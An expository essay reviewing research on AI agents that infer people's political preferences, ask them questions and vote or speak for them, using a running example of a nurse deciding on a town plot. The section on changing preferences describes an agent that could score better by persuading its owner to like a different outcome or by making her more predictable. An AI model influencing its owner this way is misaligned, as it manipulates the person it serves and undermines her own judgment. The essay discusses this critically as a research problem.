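Suppose the nurse reads local news on a site where *v* is 2, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0. She reads five articles on average and gains 5. If the site finds articles that hold her interest for longer and *q* rises to 0.875, she reads eight and gains 8. If it instead finds more tempting articles and *p* rises to 0.75, she also reads eight but gains only 2. The site records eight articles in both cases. As *p* approaches 5/6, her sessions grow to ten articles and her gain falls to zero. Beyond that, she stops visiting, and the site loses one of its most devoted readers with no warning in its figures.

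Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It is easier to accept for potato chips than for politics, because when the nurse stays up reading angry articles about the depot, her anger may be either a lapse she regrets or her real view.

### Modelling ignorance and temptation

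An agent can infer what people want more accurately if it has a model of the mistakes they make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. To represent temptation, they divided the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is a constant. With *k* = 1 and the delay in days, a person would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. On the thirtieth day, they would change their mind and take the $100.

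In one of their examples, a simulated person walks through a small town and eats at a doughnut shop on two trips and at a vegetarian café on one. Under a model without temptation, these choices imply that the person prefers doughnuts. Their program put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, because the routes suggested that the person had been tempted by the doughnut shop on the way. That is only slightly better than even, and it depends on how much random error is assumed in advance.

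They also asked 120 people to explain such routes, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The participants rated giving in to temptation, or taking a detour to avoid it, as the best explanations. This agreement is reassuring, but it shows only that the program's assumptions match those people make about each other, not that those assumptions are correct.

In politics, false beliefs may matter more than temptation. If the nurse votes for the apartments because she wrongly believes the rents will be subsidised, an agent that models her beliefs can infer that she wants low rents rather than apartments as such. The agent could not detect the false belief from her vote alone, so it would need to know what she had read or ask her.

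Combining behaviour with statements has similar advantages. Milli and colleagues would keep engagement data as a useful signal of interest but give more weight to what users say. They note that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. Engagement still dominates, partly because survey answers are much scarcer. If the nurse said "I read about the depot because it worries me", that one remark could settle how to interpret a hundred clicks.

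### Which ambiguities do harm

Her agent may not need to resolve every ambiguity, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain. If two reward functions lead to the same decision, it does no harm to confuse them. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that a person with reward function *R* would produce under unlimited observation, and *g*(*R*) the output that the agent needs. The data is good enough if, for any two reward functions,

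*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

The ambiguity is harmless if the agent only has to say whether the nurse prefers the garden or the apartments, because a gap of 2 with *β* = 1 and a gap of 1 with *β* = 2 give the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise call it unproblematic that nobody can distinguish a reward function from a positive multiple of itself, since both rank the options in the same order. But they are considering a single person, and if the town adds up the residents' utilities, *g* depends on the size of each gap, so the same ambiguity can change what gets built.

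Skalse and colleagues also prove that if data is too ambiguous for some purpose, anything computed from it is too ambiguous for that purpose. Once an agent has reduced the nurse's record to a ranking, no later calculation can recover how much she cared. A second source of data can help if it rules out reward functions that the first could not. But their proofs assume the observer already knows how the person turns goals into choices, so they do not help the agent decide whether the nurse is voting sincerely, tactically or out of habit.

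### When the agent changes what it measures

The nurse's preferences have stayed the same so far, but an agent that chooses her news, summarises the arguments and reminds her of deadlines may also change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the usual mathematics to cover this. It replaces the single reward function with a family *R*_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences and can change in response to what the AI does. The same outcome can then score badly under the preferences she had in May and well under those she has in June.

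Suppose that in May the nurse rates the garden 10 and the apartments 4. Her agent can campaign for the garden with a 50% chance of success, and if it fails the town will build the apartments, so the expected score is 7. Or the agent can spend the summer persuading her to like the apartments, until she would rate them 9, and then let them win. Persuasion is the better plan, by 9 to 7, when judged by the preferences she ends up with, but much worse, by 4 to 7, when judged by those she started with.

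Using her original preferences would remove this incentive but also hold her to opinions she had good reason to abandon, for example if she learned that the soil on the plot was contaminated. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. Each either allowed undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be practical. They also argue that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence. This can happen without bad intentions. If developers reward an agent for predicting its owner correctly, it can improve its score by learning more about her or by making her more predictable.

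Evidence that algorithms change political attitudes is weaker than theory might suggest. Milli and colleagues measured how people felt immediately after reading each tweet, and acknowledge that the effects may not last. They cite a Facebook and Instagram experiment by Guess and colleagues that found ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods from two weeks to three months. That experiment could not capture slower changes, such as writers learning to produce whatever the algorithm promotes. It also tested feeds rather than a personal agent that talks to its owner and votes for her.

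Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an agent manipulates people if it pushes them into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own goals. Applying this test requires knowing those goals, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. As a more modest precaution, the nurse could record her view of the plot before her agent starts choosing her news. She could then see how much her view had changed, but she would still have to work out whether good arguments or mere repetition had changed it.

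## What should an AI ask a person before acting for them?

The nurse's agent can ask her a direct question to settle what her clicks leave unclear. It could ask thousands of questions, but she will put up with perhaps ten, so it needs a way to compare the possible questions before asking any.

### What a question is worth

Let θ stand for whatever the agent wants to know, such as which option the nurse prefers, and let H(θ) be the agent's uncertainty about it in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question *q* is

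IG(*q*) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer)],

which is the uncertainty before asking minus the average uncertainty left afterwards.

Suppose the nurse is equally likely to support the garden or the apartments, so the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty. It could ask whether she would rent an allotment. If garden supporters say yes with probability 0.9 and apartment supporters with probability 0.1, either answer leaves the agent 90% sure which kind of voter she is. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the question provides about 0.53 bits of information. If the agent instead asks whether the town should look after its trees, and both kinds of voter say yes with probability 0.9, the odds stay at 50–50 and the question provides no information about which she supports.

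A second question as good as the one about allotments, with independent errors, would give the agent only 0.21 bits of information, because the first answer leaves less to learn.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent should not simply ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. The information gain also equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew θ. In the paper's Twenty Questions example, asking whether a mystery celebrity is European yields 0.80 bits, since the candidates split evenly and the answer is clear once you know who it is. Asking whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal yields 0.01 bits. That answer is almost as hard to predict, but knowing who the celebrity is would not make it any easier.

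Language models are not naturally good at choosing questions this way. GPT-4o identified 45 of 100 animals when Choudhury and colleagues simply told it to ask informative questions, and 93 when their program calculated the gain of each candidate question and asked the best one. The score fell to 25 when the program did not discard guesses that contradicted earlier answers.

They also tested the method on film tastes, but the 200 "users" were language models with written profiles that were set before the first question and never changed. The nurse, however, may form her preference while answering, in which case the agent is partly creating the θ it is trying to measure.

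### Pairs, questionnaires and interviews

Asking people to choose between two options at a time works well for short lists. Three comparisons are enough to rank the three uses for the plot. But thirty options make 435 pairs, and even an agent that skips every pair it can work out from earlier answers may need at least 108 comparisons.

Questionnaires ask about issues instead and infer the choice from the answers. Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, gives everyone the same 75 questions or a quick version. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) explains that the quick version contains the 30 policy questions Smartvote's designers consider most important. An adaptive questionnaire chooses each question based on the previous answers. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that this lets voters answer fewer questions but makes the recommendation somewhat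 less accurate.

Asking far fewer questions can reduce accuracy only slightly. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used answers to the World Values Survey from 5,652 people in the United States and Britain. Its program repeatedly picks the question expected to reveal most about the answers it has to predict, and stops when the best remaining question would add too little. For 848 new people, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept 94% of the improvement in accuracy that the full questionnaire gives. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, kept at most 42%.

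However, the 94% is a share of a small improvement. The two methods differed in accuracy by 1.65 percentage points, which suggests that the full questionnaire improved predictions by little more than three points. On a second survey, about medicine, science, risk and people's general worldview, the program kept only 62.5% of the improvement after asking a quarter of the questions. Xu and colleagues also found that adjusting a model to a person's values could make it worse at predicting that person's answer when the person agreed with the majority.

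A questionnaire can only cover topics its designers thought of. In an open interview, the nurse can say that she would accept the apartments if hospital staff got some of them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of interviews by a language model, an approach called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes by inventing examples for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions. It then predicted their answers to new cases. Comparison groups instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled ready-made examples. Each of the 388 participants across all groups dealt with one of three subjects: which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

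Interviews gave better final predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the researchers also took speed into account. People generally found interviews no more tiring than writing, and often less. In the paragraphs, people sometimes described their own preferences incorrectly. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

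Stealing bread was the subject closest to politics, and there the interviews' advantage over written paragraphs was not statistically significant. To check whether the interviews had changed people's preferences, Li and colleagues compared the answers of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and saw no difference. But with 20 to 30 people per group, this check could easily miss a small shift, and it would miss even large shifts if the interviews pushed some people one way and others the opposite way.

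Many of GATE's successors train models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of them, STaR-GATE, which teaches a model to ask for more information when a request is ambiguous. *TO-GATE* (2025) penalises ineffective questions during training, but GPT-4 generated the conversations used in its experiments. This is a serious weakness for political uses, because Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could stand in for their participants on questions about articles and email addresses but not on the ethics of stealing bread.

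Other researchers have interviewed real people about politics. *Agora* (2026) describes voice interviews in which an AI asked 90 people about their lives and then about policies such as the minimum wage, so that a model could predict how much each person would support a given policy. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports on a German-language survey that included text and voice conversations about politics. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues had agents interview people and then speak for them in a discussion.

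### Thirty students train their agents

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether an agent can learn from conversation to vote as its owner would. Thirty undergraduates in a Stanford class first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would be used as a test. In class, each student then talked to an agent about how they wanted it to vote. The system saved what they said in a file and added the file to the instructions of a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not retrained. The agents then voted on the same ten proposals.

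The students planned their own interviews and invented methods that Hall had not expected. One began with a paragraph about labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that the agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, which meant that the information gain of its questions had fallen close to zero. So she told it to ask ten quick questions that she would find difficult and controversial, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare.

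A second student answered only a few questions, then asked the agent to challenge his values and make him defend them. The agent occasionally summarised what it had learned so that he could correct it. Both students' agents matched all ten of their votes.

Another student gave only five answers, but each was a long set of rules with exceptions and preferred sources of evidence. His rule on emissions also applied to pollution and deforestation, but not to proposals about ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies. A fourth let the agent choose the questions, and after ten he asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on subjects they had not discussed. It had correctly inferred that he wanted companies to be transparent but did not want to restrict them, though he had never said so. The fifth had the agent read the newsletters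 she followed and write her a "constitution" based on them. This has the same problem as using clicks, because people also read writers they disagree with.

On average, the agents matched 62% of their owners' votes, which Hall and colleagues call "hardly impressive". They were more encouraged that two agents matched every vote, and put the odds of this happening by coin-tossing at roughly 1 in 4,600. That is the chance that at least two of 22 agents would match all ten votes by tossing coins, when each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. With thirty agents, the chance would be about 1 in 2,500.

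But the agents were more accurate than coin tosses. An agent that is right 62% of the time has a 0.62¹⁰ chance of a perfect score, or about 0.8%. The chance of at least two perfect scores is then 1.5% among 22 agents and 2.6% among 30. These figures assume that all the agents were equally accurate. If half of 22 agents were right 80% of the time and the other half 44%, the average would still be 62%, but the chance of at least two perfect scores would be about a third. The two successful students may have trained their agents better, or they may have held more predictable views. Only one student is known to have used each method, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

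The average is hard to interpret because Hall and colleagues do not compare it with a majority-answer baseline. Suppose that on a typical proposal 65% of the class voted the same way. A program with no information about any student could score 65% by always giving the majority's answer, beating the trained agents. Xu and colleagues included a comparison of this kind. The class could also have tested the agents before any training, and asked the students to vote again to see how often they gave the same answers.

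The experiment therefore shows that people can teach an agent in very different ways, but it doesn't show that any of them works. The interviews had also left out which issues people cared about enough to fight for, so most agents lacked this information when they traded votes in a mock legislature a week later.

### Questions that cannot change the winner

The students wanted their agents to know them well. But the town only has to choose between the garden, the apartments and the depot, and much of what an agent could learn about the nurse wouldn't affect which one wins.

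Suppose the option with the most first choices wins, and 14 of the 19 residents have answered, with eight choosing the garden, four the apartments and two the depot. An option is a possible winner if some set of answers from the remaining five would make it win, and a necessary winner if every set would. The depot can reach only seven votes, so it is no longer a possible winner. The apartments can win only if all five choose them. As soon as one of the five chooses the garden, it is a necessary winner, and the other four residents' answers cannot change the decision.

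*The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies how many questions this can save. In its model, an agent can ask a voter for her favourite option, then her second favourite, and so on. The paper compares the number of questions a method asks with the fewest that someone who already knew every ballot would need to prove the result. When only first choices count, asking everybody takes at most twice this minimum, because if fewer than half the voters have answered, the rest could all pick another option and make it win. No method can guarantee a lower ratio. In the town, the minimum is ten questions and asking everybody takes 19.

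Other voting rules require different questions. Suppose the first choices are nine for the garden, seven for the apartments and three for the depot. If only first choices count, the garden wins. Under the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, any of the three could still win, depending on the voters' second choices. The garden could get 18 to 28 points, the apartments 14 to 26 and the depot 6 to 22.

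The town might instead want a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head to head. The garden needs ten votes in each contest and already has nine. It wins both if at least one depot supporter prefers it to the apartments and at least one apartment supporter prefers it to the depot, so two more answers could be enough. Nobody needs to ask the nine garden supporters anything else. But if all three depot supporters prefer the apartments to the garden, the apartments beat the garden 10–9.

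The savings are small with three options, but they matter more on online platforms where people vote on thousands of proposed statements. Shah and Yu prove that, for any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, the worst-case ratio to the minimum grows in proportion to the number of options. For the Borda count, they give a method whose worst-case ratio grows only with the square root of that number.

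Real ballots require fewer questions than the worst case. In another of their methods, voters give their next choice in each round, and each voter stops once she has ranked every option that can still win. On at least 7,000 sets of real ballots for each voting rule, this method typically used about twice the minimum number of questions.

Asking fewer questions has drawbacks in politics. If the town stops after ten residents have said "garden", the other nine have had no say, and nobody can later recount the ballots under the Borda count because the town never collected full rankings. The residents may also value being asked. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question that cannot change what an agent believes, may do or should do has no value as information, but may still be worth asking out of politeness or to maintain a relationship.

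### When to interrupt the nurse

In practice, the agents would usually have predictions rather than ballots, so the winner would seldom be certain. The nurse's agent then has to decide whether its guess about her is good enough to vote on. In Buterin's proposal, it would ask whenever it was unsure about something important. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more exact rule:

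net value of asking = expected result after asking − expected result of acting now − cost of asking.

The agent asks the question with the highest net value and acts once no question has a positive one.

Suppose only the garden and the apartments are left, the agent is 70% sure that the nurse wants the garden, and getting her preferred option is worth 10 points to her. Asking would raise the chance of voting correctly from 70% to 100%, but this helps only if her vote decides the result. If each of the other 18 residents is equally likely to choose either option, they split 9–9 about 18.5% of the time, so asking is worth 0.3 × 10 × 0.185, or about 0.56 points. If each of them has a 70% chance of choosing the garden, they tie only 3.9% of the time, so asking is worth about 0.12 points. If interrupting her is as bad for her as losing 0.2 points, the agent should ask in the close contest but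 not in the lopsided one.

A simpler agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below 80% would interrupt her in both cases. It would also treat votes on the plot and on the colour of the benches alike. Dong and colleagues compared their rule with such thresholds on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight bookings and online shopping. It matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. None of these tasks was political, and all had a correct answer or a score to aim for.

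The burden of answering an agent's questions depends on more than their number. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many times an agent can interrupt and adds a penalty for questions that are demanding or avoidable. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that how harmful an interruption is depends on its timing, so the agent should not message the nurse at three in the morning while she is with a patient. Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself, for instance in an old message from her. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates that the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits if asking is a small burden, but search for longer first if the burden is large.

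People may dislike being asked questions, even useful ones. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), a study of 50 Americans, found that they most often preferred that a chatbot answer directly instead of asking something back. They were more receptive to questions when they had come for advice or brought a dilemma, which is perhaps closer to how the nurse would approach a vote on the plot.

The calculation also has a flaw that appears only when all 19 agents use it. Each agent decides whether to ask its owner by predicting how the other residents will vote. If all the agents run on a model that overestimates support for gardens, each will predict an easy win for the garden, conclude that its owner's vote won't matter and not ask her. The garden then wins without any agent having asked its owner. The town could guard against this by requiring every agent to ask its owner about a few randomly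 chosen votes, including ones it would otherwise not ask about.

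## How accurately do AI systems predict a person's political choices, and do the errors cancel?

The 19 agents can't ask the people they represent about everything, so they will cast some votes based on predictions. How accurate these predictions look depends heavily on the measure used.

### What counts as accurate

The obvious measure of accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the agent predicts correctly. Like the Stanford agents' 62%, this share is hard to interpret without knowing the score from always guessing the majority's answer.

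People also contradict themselves, so some researchers retest them and divide the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If an agent matches 70% of the nurse's answers and she repeats 80% of them two weeks later, its relative accuracy is 87.5%. This division inflates the score even of an agent with no information about the person, and a good agent can score more than 100%. Suppose the nurse has six reasons to favor the garden and four to favor the apartments, and answers each time from one reason chosen at random. She would repeat her answer only 52% of the time. An agent that always predicted "garden" would be right 60% of the time, which gives it a relative accuracy of 115%.

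Correlation measures how well the agents' predictions distinguish between people. On a given question, it is high if the residents predicted to support the garden strongly do support it more than their neighbours. Predicting the same answer for everyone does not produce a high correlation, however popular that answer is.

These measures all compare answers. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, a paper from Google DeepMind, compare outcomes instead. They argue that requiring an agent to copy its owner exactly is too strict, because the nurse's spelling has no effect on what the town builds. It is also too lax, because small differences can grow over several rounds of discussion. Their measure of how far a set of agents departs from the people it represents is

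*D* = max over *τ* and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(*ω*) with the people], E[*Q*(*ω*) with the agents] ).

*τ* is the procedure, such as a voting rule or a mediated discussion, and *ω* is the outcome it produces. *Q* lists how much each participant gains from that outcome, E is the average over chance, and *L* measures the difference between the two lists. The maximum is the worst case among the procedures and payoffs under consideration. If *D* is zero, each participant can expect to do equally well whether they take part themselves or send their agent.

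An agent can pass this test under one voting procedure and fail it under another. Suppose the nurse ranks the garden first, the apartments second and the depot third, and her agent swaps the last two. If only first choices count, the swap doesn't affect the result. But under the Borda count, the depot gets a point that she would have given to the apartments, which could change the winner.

The definition also allows errors that don't change the outcome. If the garden is winning 15–4, the nurse's agent can vote against her wishes without affecting anybody's payoff. If her agent and her neighbour's agent each cast the other's vote, the total stays the same. The nurse would probably still object if she looked up her ballot, but allowing these errors is reasonable when simulating a town meeting to improve its rules, which is the use Jarrett and colleagues have in mind. They do not recommend letting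 such agents replace accountable people.

### Standing in for one person or a whole group

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of 1,662 discussions among groups of three to five people in Britain. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to tax fortunes above £10 million. A language model drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained models to write the critiques, using data from 1,828 participants, and tested them on 462 other people and on new questions. For each person, these models received their opinion on the current question and their opinions and critiques on other questions.

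The researchers then replaced either one person's critique or everybody's with critiques from a model, and estimated how much the participants would agree with the revised statement. Critiques from untrained models made the statements clearly worse for the people whose critiques were replaced. With trained models, estimated agreement fell little or not at all.

The larger trained model, with 30 billion parameters, also captured details that the smaller one missed. For example, one participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The large model's output included this worry, while the small model's output said that the draft captured the nuances of the issue well.

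The researchers also had another language model compare the statements with the originals. Replacing one person made little difference in this comparison, even when the replacement was poor. The researchers think this is because the mediating model tends to disregard outlying critiques. An agent could therefore misrepresent the only dissenter in a group and still pass this test, because the procedure would have ignored the dissenter anyway.

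The agents' task was easy in one respect because each person had already written an opinion on the question, whereas the nurse's agent may have to vote on something she has never mentioned. Also, a model, rather than the participants themselves, judged how much the participants would agree with the results.

### Predicting Brazilians from their demographics

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) ran an early test of this harder task in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers had made on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Each choice was between two of 67 proposals from the programmes of the main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. A volunteer might choose between investing in renewable energy and strengthening subsidised pharmacies, for example. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half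 the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. Llama 2 was right 77% of the time, and GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon were right 69–70% of the time.

The models predicted choices more accurately than a party-line rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose proposals from Lula's programme, for instance, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The models were also right 65–77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. So the models had learned something about people's preferences beyond party loyalty, which Hidalgo's plan to split party programmes into separate issues requires.

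But the models knew the people in the test half only by their demographics, such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Two left-wing women of 30 with degrees and homes in Rio would have received the same predictions even if their views differed. Some of the accuracy may not have come from demographics, because a model could learn from the first half of the participants which proposals were popular with nearly everyone. A rule that always chose the more popular proposal would have been a tougher comparison. When the researchers left out some of the demographic details, the models' predictions for the whole group hardly changed, which suggests that they relied heavily on general popularity.

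Agents that vote by demographic prediction can elect the wrong option even when their predictions are as accurate as demographics allow. Suppose 11 of the town's residents are over 60, of whom six want the garden and five want the apartments. The eight younger residents all want the apartments. Agents that know only their owners' ages will be most accurate if they vote for the garden when the owner is over 60 and for the apartments otherwise. Their votes will match the preferences of 14 of the 19 residents, or 74%. The garden will win 11–8, though 13 residents want the apartments.

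All six models were also more accurate for self-described liberals (here meaning left-wing) than for conservatives and centrists. They were more accurate for college-educated people as well. The researchers balanced the training data for these comparisons, so the larger number of liberals among the volunteers does not explain the gap. Some predictions changed when the two proposals swapped places. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of augmented democracy, but the models they used are now several generations old.

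### Two hours of conversation

An agent that has talked to its owner should have more information about her than her age and education. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. The survey covers politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. The researchers have since updated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in 2026. They gave the model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict answers they had withheld.

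| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched on 150 questions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Predictions from the interview and survey together matched people's answers 92% as often as people matched their own when asked again, but guessing the most common answer already scores 75% on that scale. The interview and survey therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency.

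A shorter interview might be nearly as accurate. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But a random fifth of a long conversation probably covers more subjects than a 24-minute conversation would, so an interview that short might be somewhat less accurate.

The researchers had removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. An agent can legitimately learn this way, but its accuracy will depend on whether its owner has said anything relevant.

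The extra information did not help predict choices about money. Participants played five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with another player. None of the simulations built on Claude predicted these choices better than assuming everyone would choose the average. The interviews may reveal what people value, but not how they act when it costs them money. A vote to raise one's own taxes is partly like a survey answer and partly like a game, so it is unclear which result applies.

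### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins on a much wider range of subjects. They created each twin by giving GPT-4.1 a person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics and privacy to luxury goods.

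Earlier results had looked promising, with a relative accuracy of 88% in a previous test of twins built from the same 500 answers and 85% in the original 2024 version of Park's study. In the new studies, Peng and colleagues scored each answer by how close it came to the person's own, as a share of the scale's full range. The twins scored 74.8%. The same model scored 74.6% when given only people's demographics and 73.4% when given no information about them, while random numbers scored 62.9%. Using hundreds of a person's answers therefore improved the score by 1.4 percentage points compared with giving the model no information.

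The correlation between people and their twins averaged 0.20 and was lower on political outcomes. Demographics alone gave an average of 0.15. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the participants' earlier answers, but no variant exceeded 0.23.

The personal data improved correlation more than accuracy. Suppose, for example, that the nurse rates the depot 2 out of 7 and her neighbour rates it 4. An agent given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, so it is off by one point each time. Their twins predict 3 and 5, which are also off by one point but put the two people in the right order. If an agent votes yes whenever the predicted rating is above 4, the neighbour's twin will vote for the depot even though he is undecided.

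Twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to the person's own answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes the same tendency in predictions of personality questionnaires. The average error was often low because the models stayed close to a typical person's answers. Only a few combinations of model and trait, mostly involving GPT-4, showed clear signs that the model was predicting the individual.

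Park and colleagues obtained much better results. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation between people and their simulations was 0.64, using a measure that allows for coarse answer scales. They also repeated one of Peng's comparisons. When the model was given only a person's demographics, its answers matched those of a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. When it was given the person's interview and survey, its answers matched the generic ones 64% of the time and the person's own 73% of the time.

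Different models may explain part of this gap, but the questions probably matter more. Park's participants talked for two hours about their lives and society, and the model then predicted their views on related subjects. Over half of the information behind Peng's twins came from personality tests, which had little bearing on what many of the new studies asked about. If the questions do matter more, the agent would learn much less about the nurse's view of the plot from a long personality questionnaire than from a short conversation about housing and buses.

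### When the errors cancel

An agent that is often wrong about its owner might still be good enough for an election if mistakes in one direction offset mistakes in the other. Suppose 52% of a city's voters want the garden and 48% want the apartments, and each agent has a 75% chance of voting as its owner would. The garden gets the votes of the supporters whom the agents read correctly and of the opponents whom they misread:

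0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.51.

The expected result is 51–49, so the side with the true majority is still ahead, but its lead has halved. In general, if predictions have accuracy *a* for supporters of both sides, the expected lead is the true lead multiplied by 2*a* − 1.

Random errors can overturn a smaller lead more easily. With 1,000 agents, the garden gets 510 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, and loses about 23% of the time if a coin toss settles ties. With 10,000 agents, it loses only about 1% of the time, because the lead grows faster than the random variation in votes. Errors cancel less reliably in small electorates. If the 19 residents are split 10–9 and their agents are 75% accurate, the less popular option wins about 45% of the time.

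Gudiño and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of cancellation. For each proposal, they calculated how often people chose it when it was one of the two on offer. They then used *R*² to measure how well a small sample could reproduce these rates for all 267 participants, with 100% meaning a perfect fit. A 5% sample, or about 13 people, reached roughly 30%. Adding a model's predictions for about 51 more people raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

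This is a large improvement for the smallest sample, where 13 people's choices gave a very noisy estimate for 67 proposals. But *R*² would still be 100% if the predictions overstated every proposal's popularity by 10 points, or halved all the gaps between proposals. It is also a poor guide to whether the predictions put two closely matched proposals in the right order.

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that GPT-4 agreed with people more on the collective result than on individual votes. The study used the votes of 180 students in Zurich on how to spend 60,000 francs on 24 possible city projects. The researchers gave GPT-4 each student's stated priorities, such as transport or a particular district, and had it choose five projects. It typically agreed with the student on about two of the five, compared with one for random choices. But when the researchers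 added up all the votes, the students' ranking and GPT-4's put about 77% of pairs of projects in the same order.

Much of this agreement did not depend on information about individual voters. Given only the information that the voters were students in Zurich, GPT-4 put about 70% of the pairs in the same order as the real students did.

### When they add up

Errors cancel only if they are about equally likely in both directions. Suppose the agents are right about 70% of the garden's supporters and 80% of the apartments' supporters. Their average accuracy is still almost exactly 75%, but the garden's expected share is now

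0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.46.

More voters make this worse. With 1,000 agents, the garden still wins about once in 500 elections, but with 10,000 agents its defeat is practically certain. If *p* is the garden's true support, and *a* and *b* are the agents' accuracies for its supporters and opponents, the garden can expect to win only if

*p* > (*b* − ½) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

At 70% and 80%, it needs more than 60% of the real voters. Even at 70% and 75%, it needs about 56%.

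Gaps of this size are realistic. In Park's study, accuracy for the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups differed by 7.9 percentage points with demographics alone and by 5.2 with the interview and survey. The groups' own consistency on retest also differed by 5.2 points, so some of the gap may reflect people who are harder to predict. Even so, if the supporters of one option are less certain of their views, agents will misread more of them and the option will lose votes.

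Agents that run on the same model can also share a slant that varies from question to question. Suppose the agents are again 75% accurate on both sides, but the slant moves the garden's share up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The garden, with an expected share of 51%, then loses about 31% of the time, however many people vote. Using several models may not help much. The majority prediction of the six models that Gudiño and colleagues tested worked no better than the single models did, as one would expect if the models tended to make the same mistakes.

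Yang and colleagues found several errors that the agents shared. Without personal information, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, especially cycling. When given a student's priorities, it followed them too closely. The students themselves gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category and spread the rest more widely, perhaps because they were also thinking of other people. If the nurse once told an agent like this that she cared about transport, it might vote for the depot every time. Changing the order or numbering of the projects also changed the agents' collective ranking. Each agent's explanation of its vote still looked convincing, so the nurse could not have detected the problem by reading her own agent's reasons.

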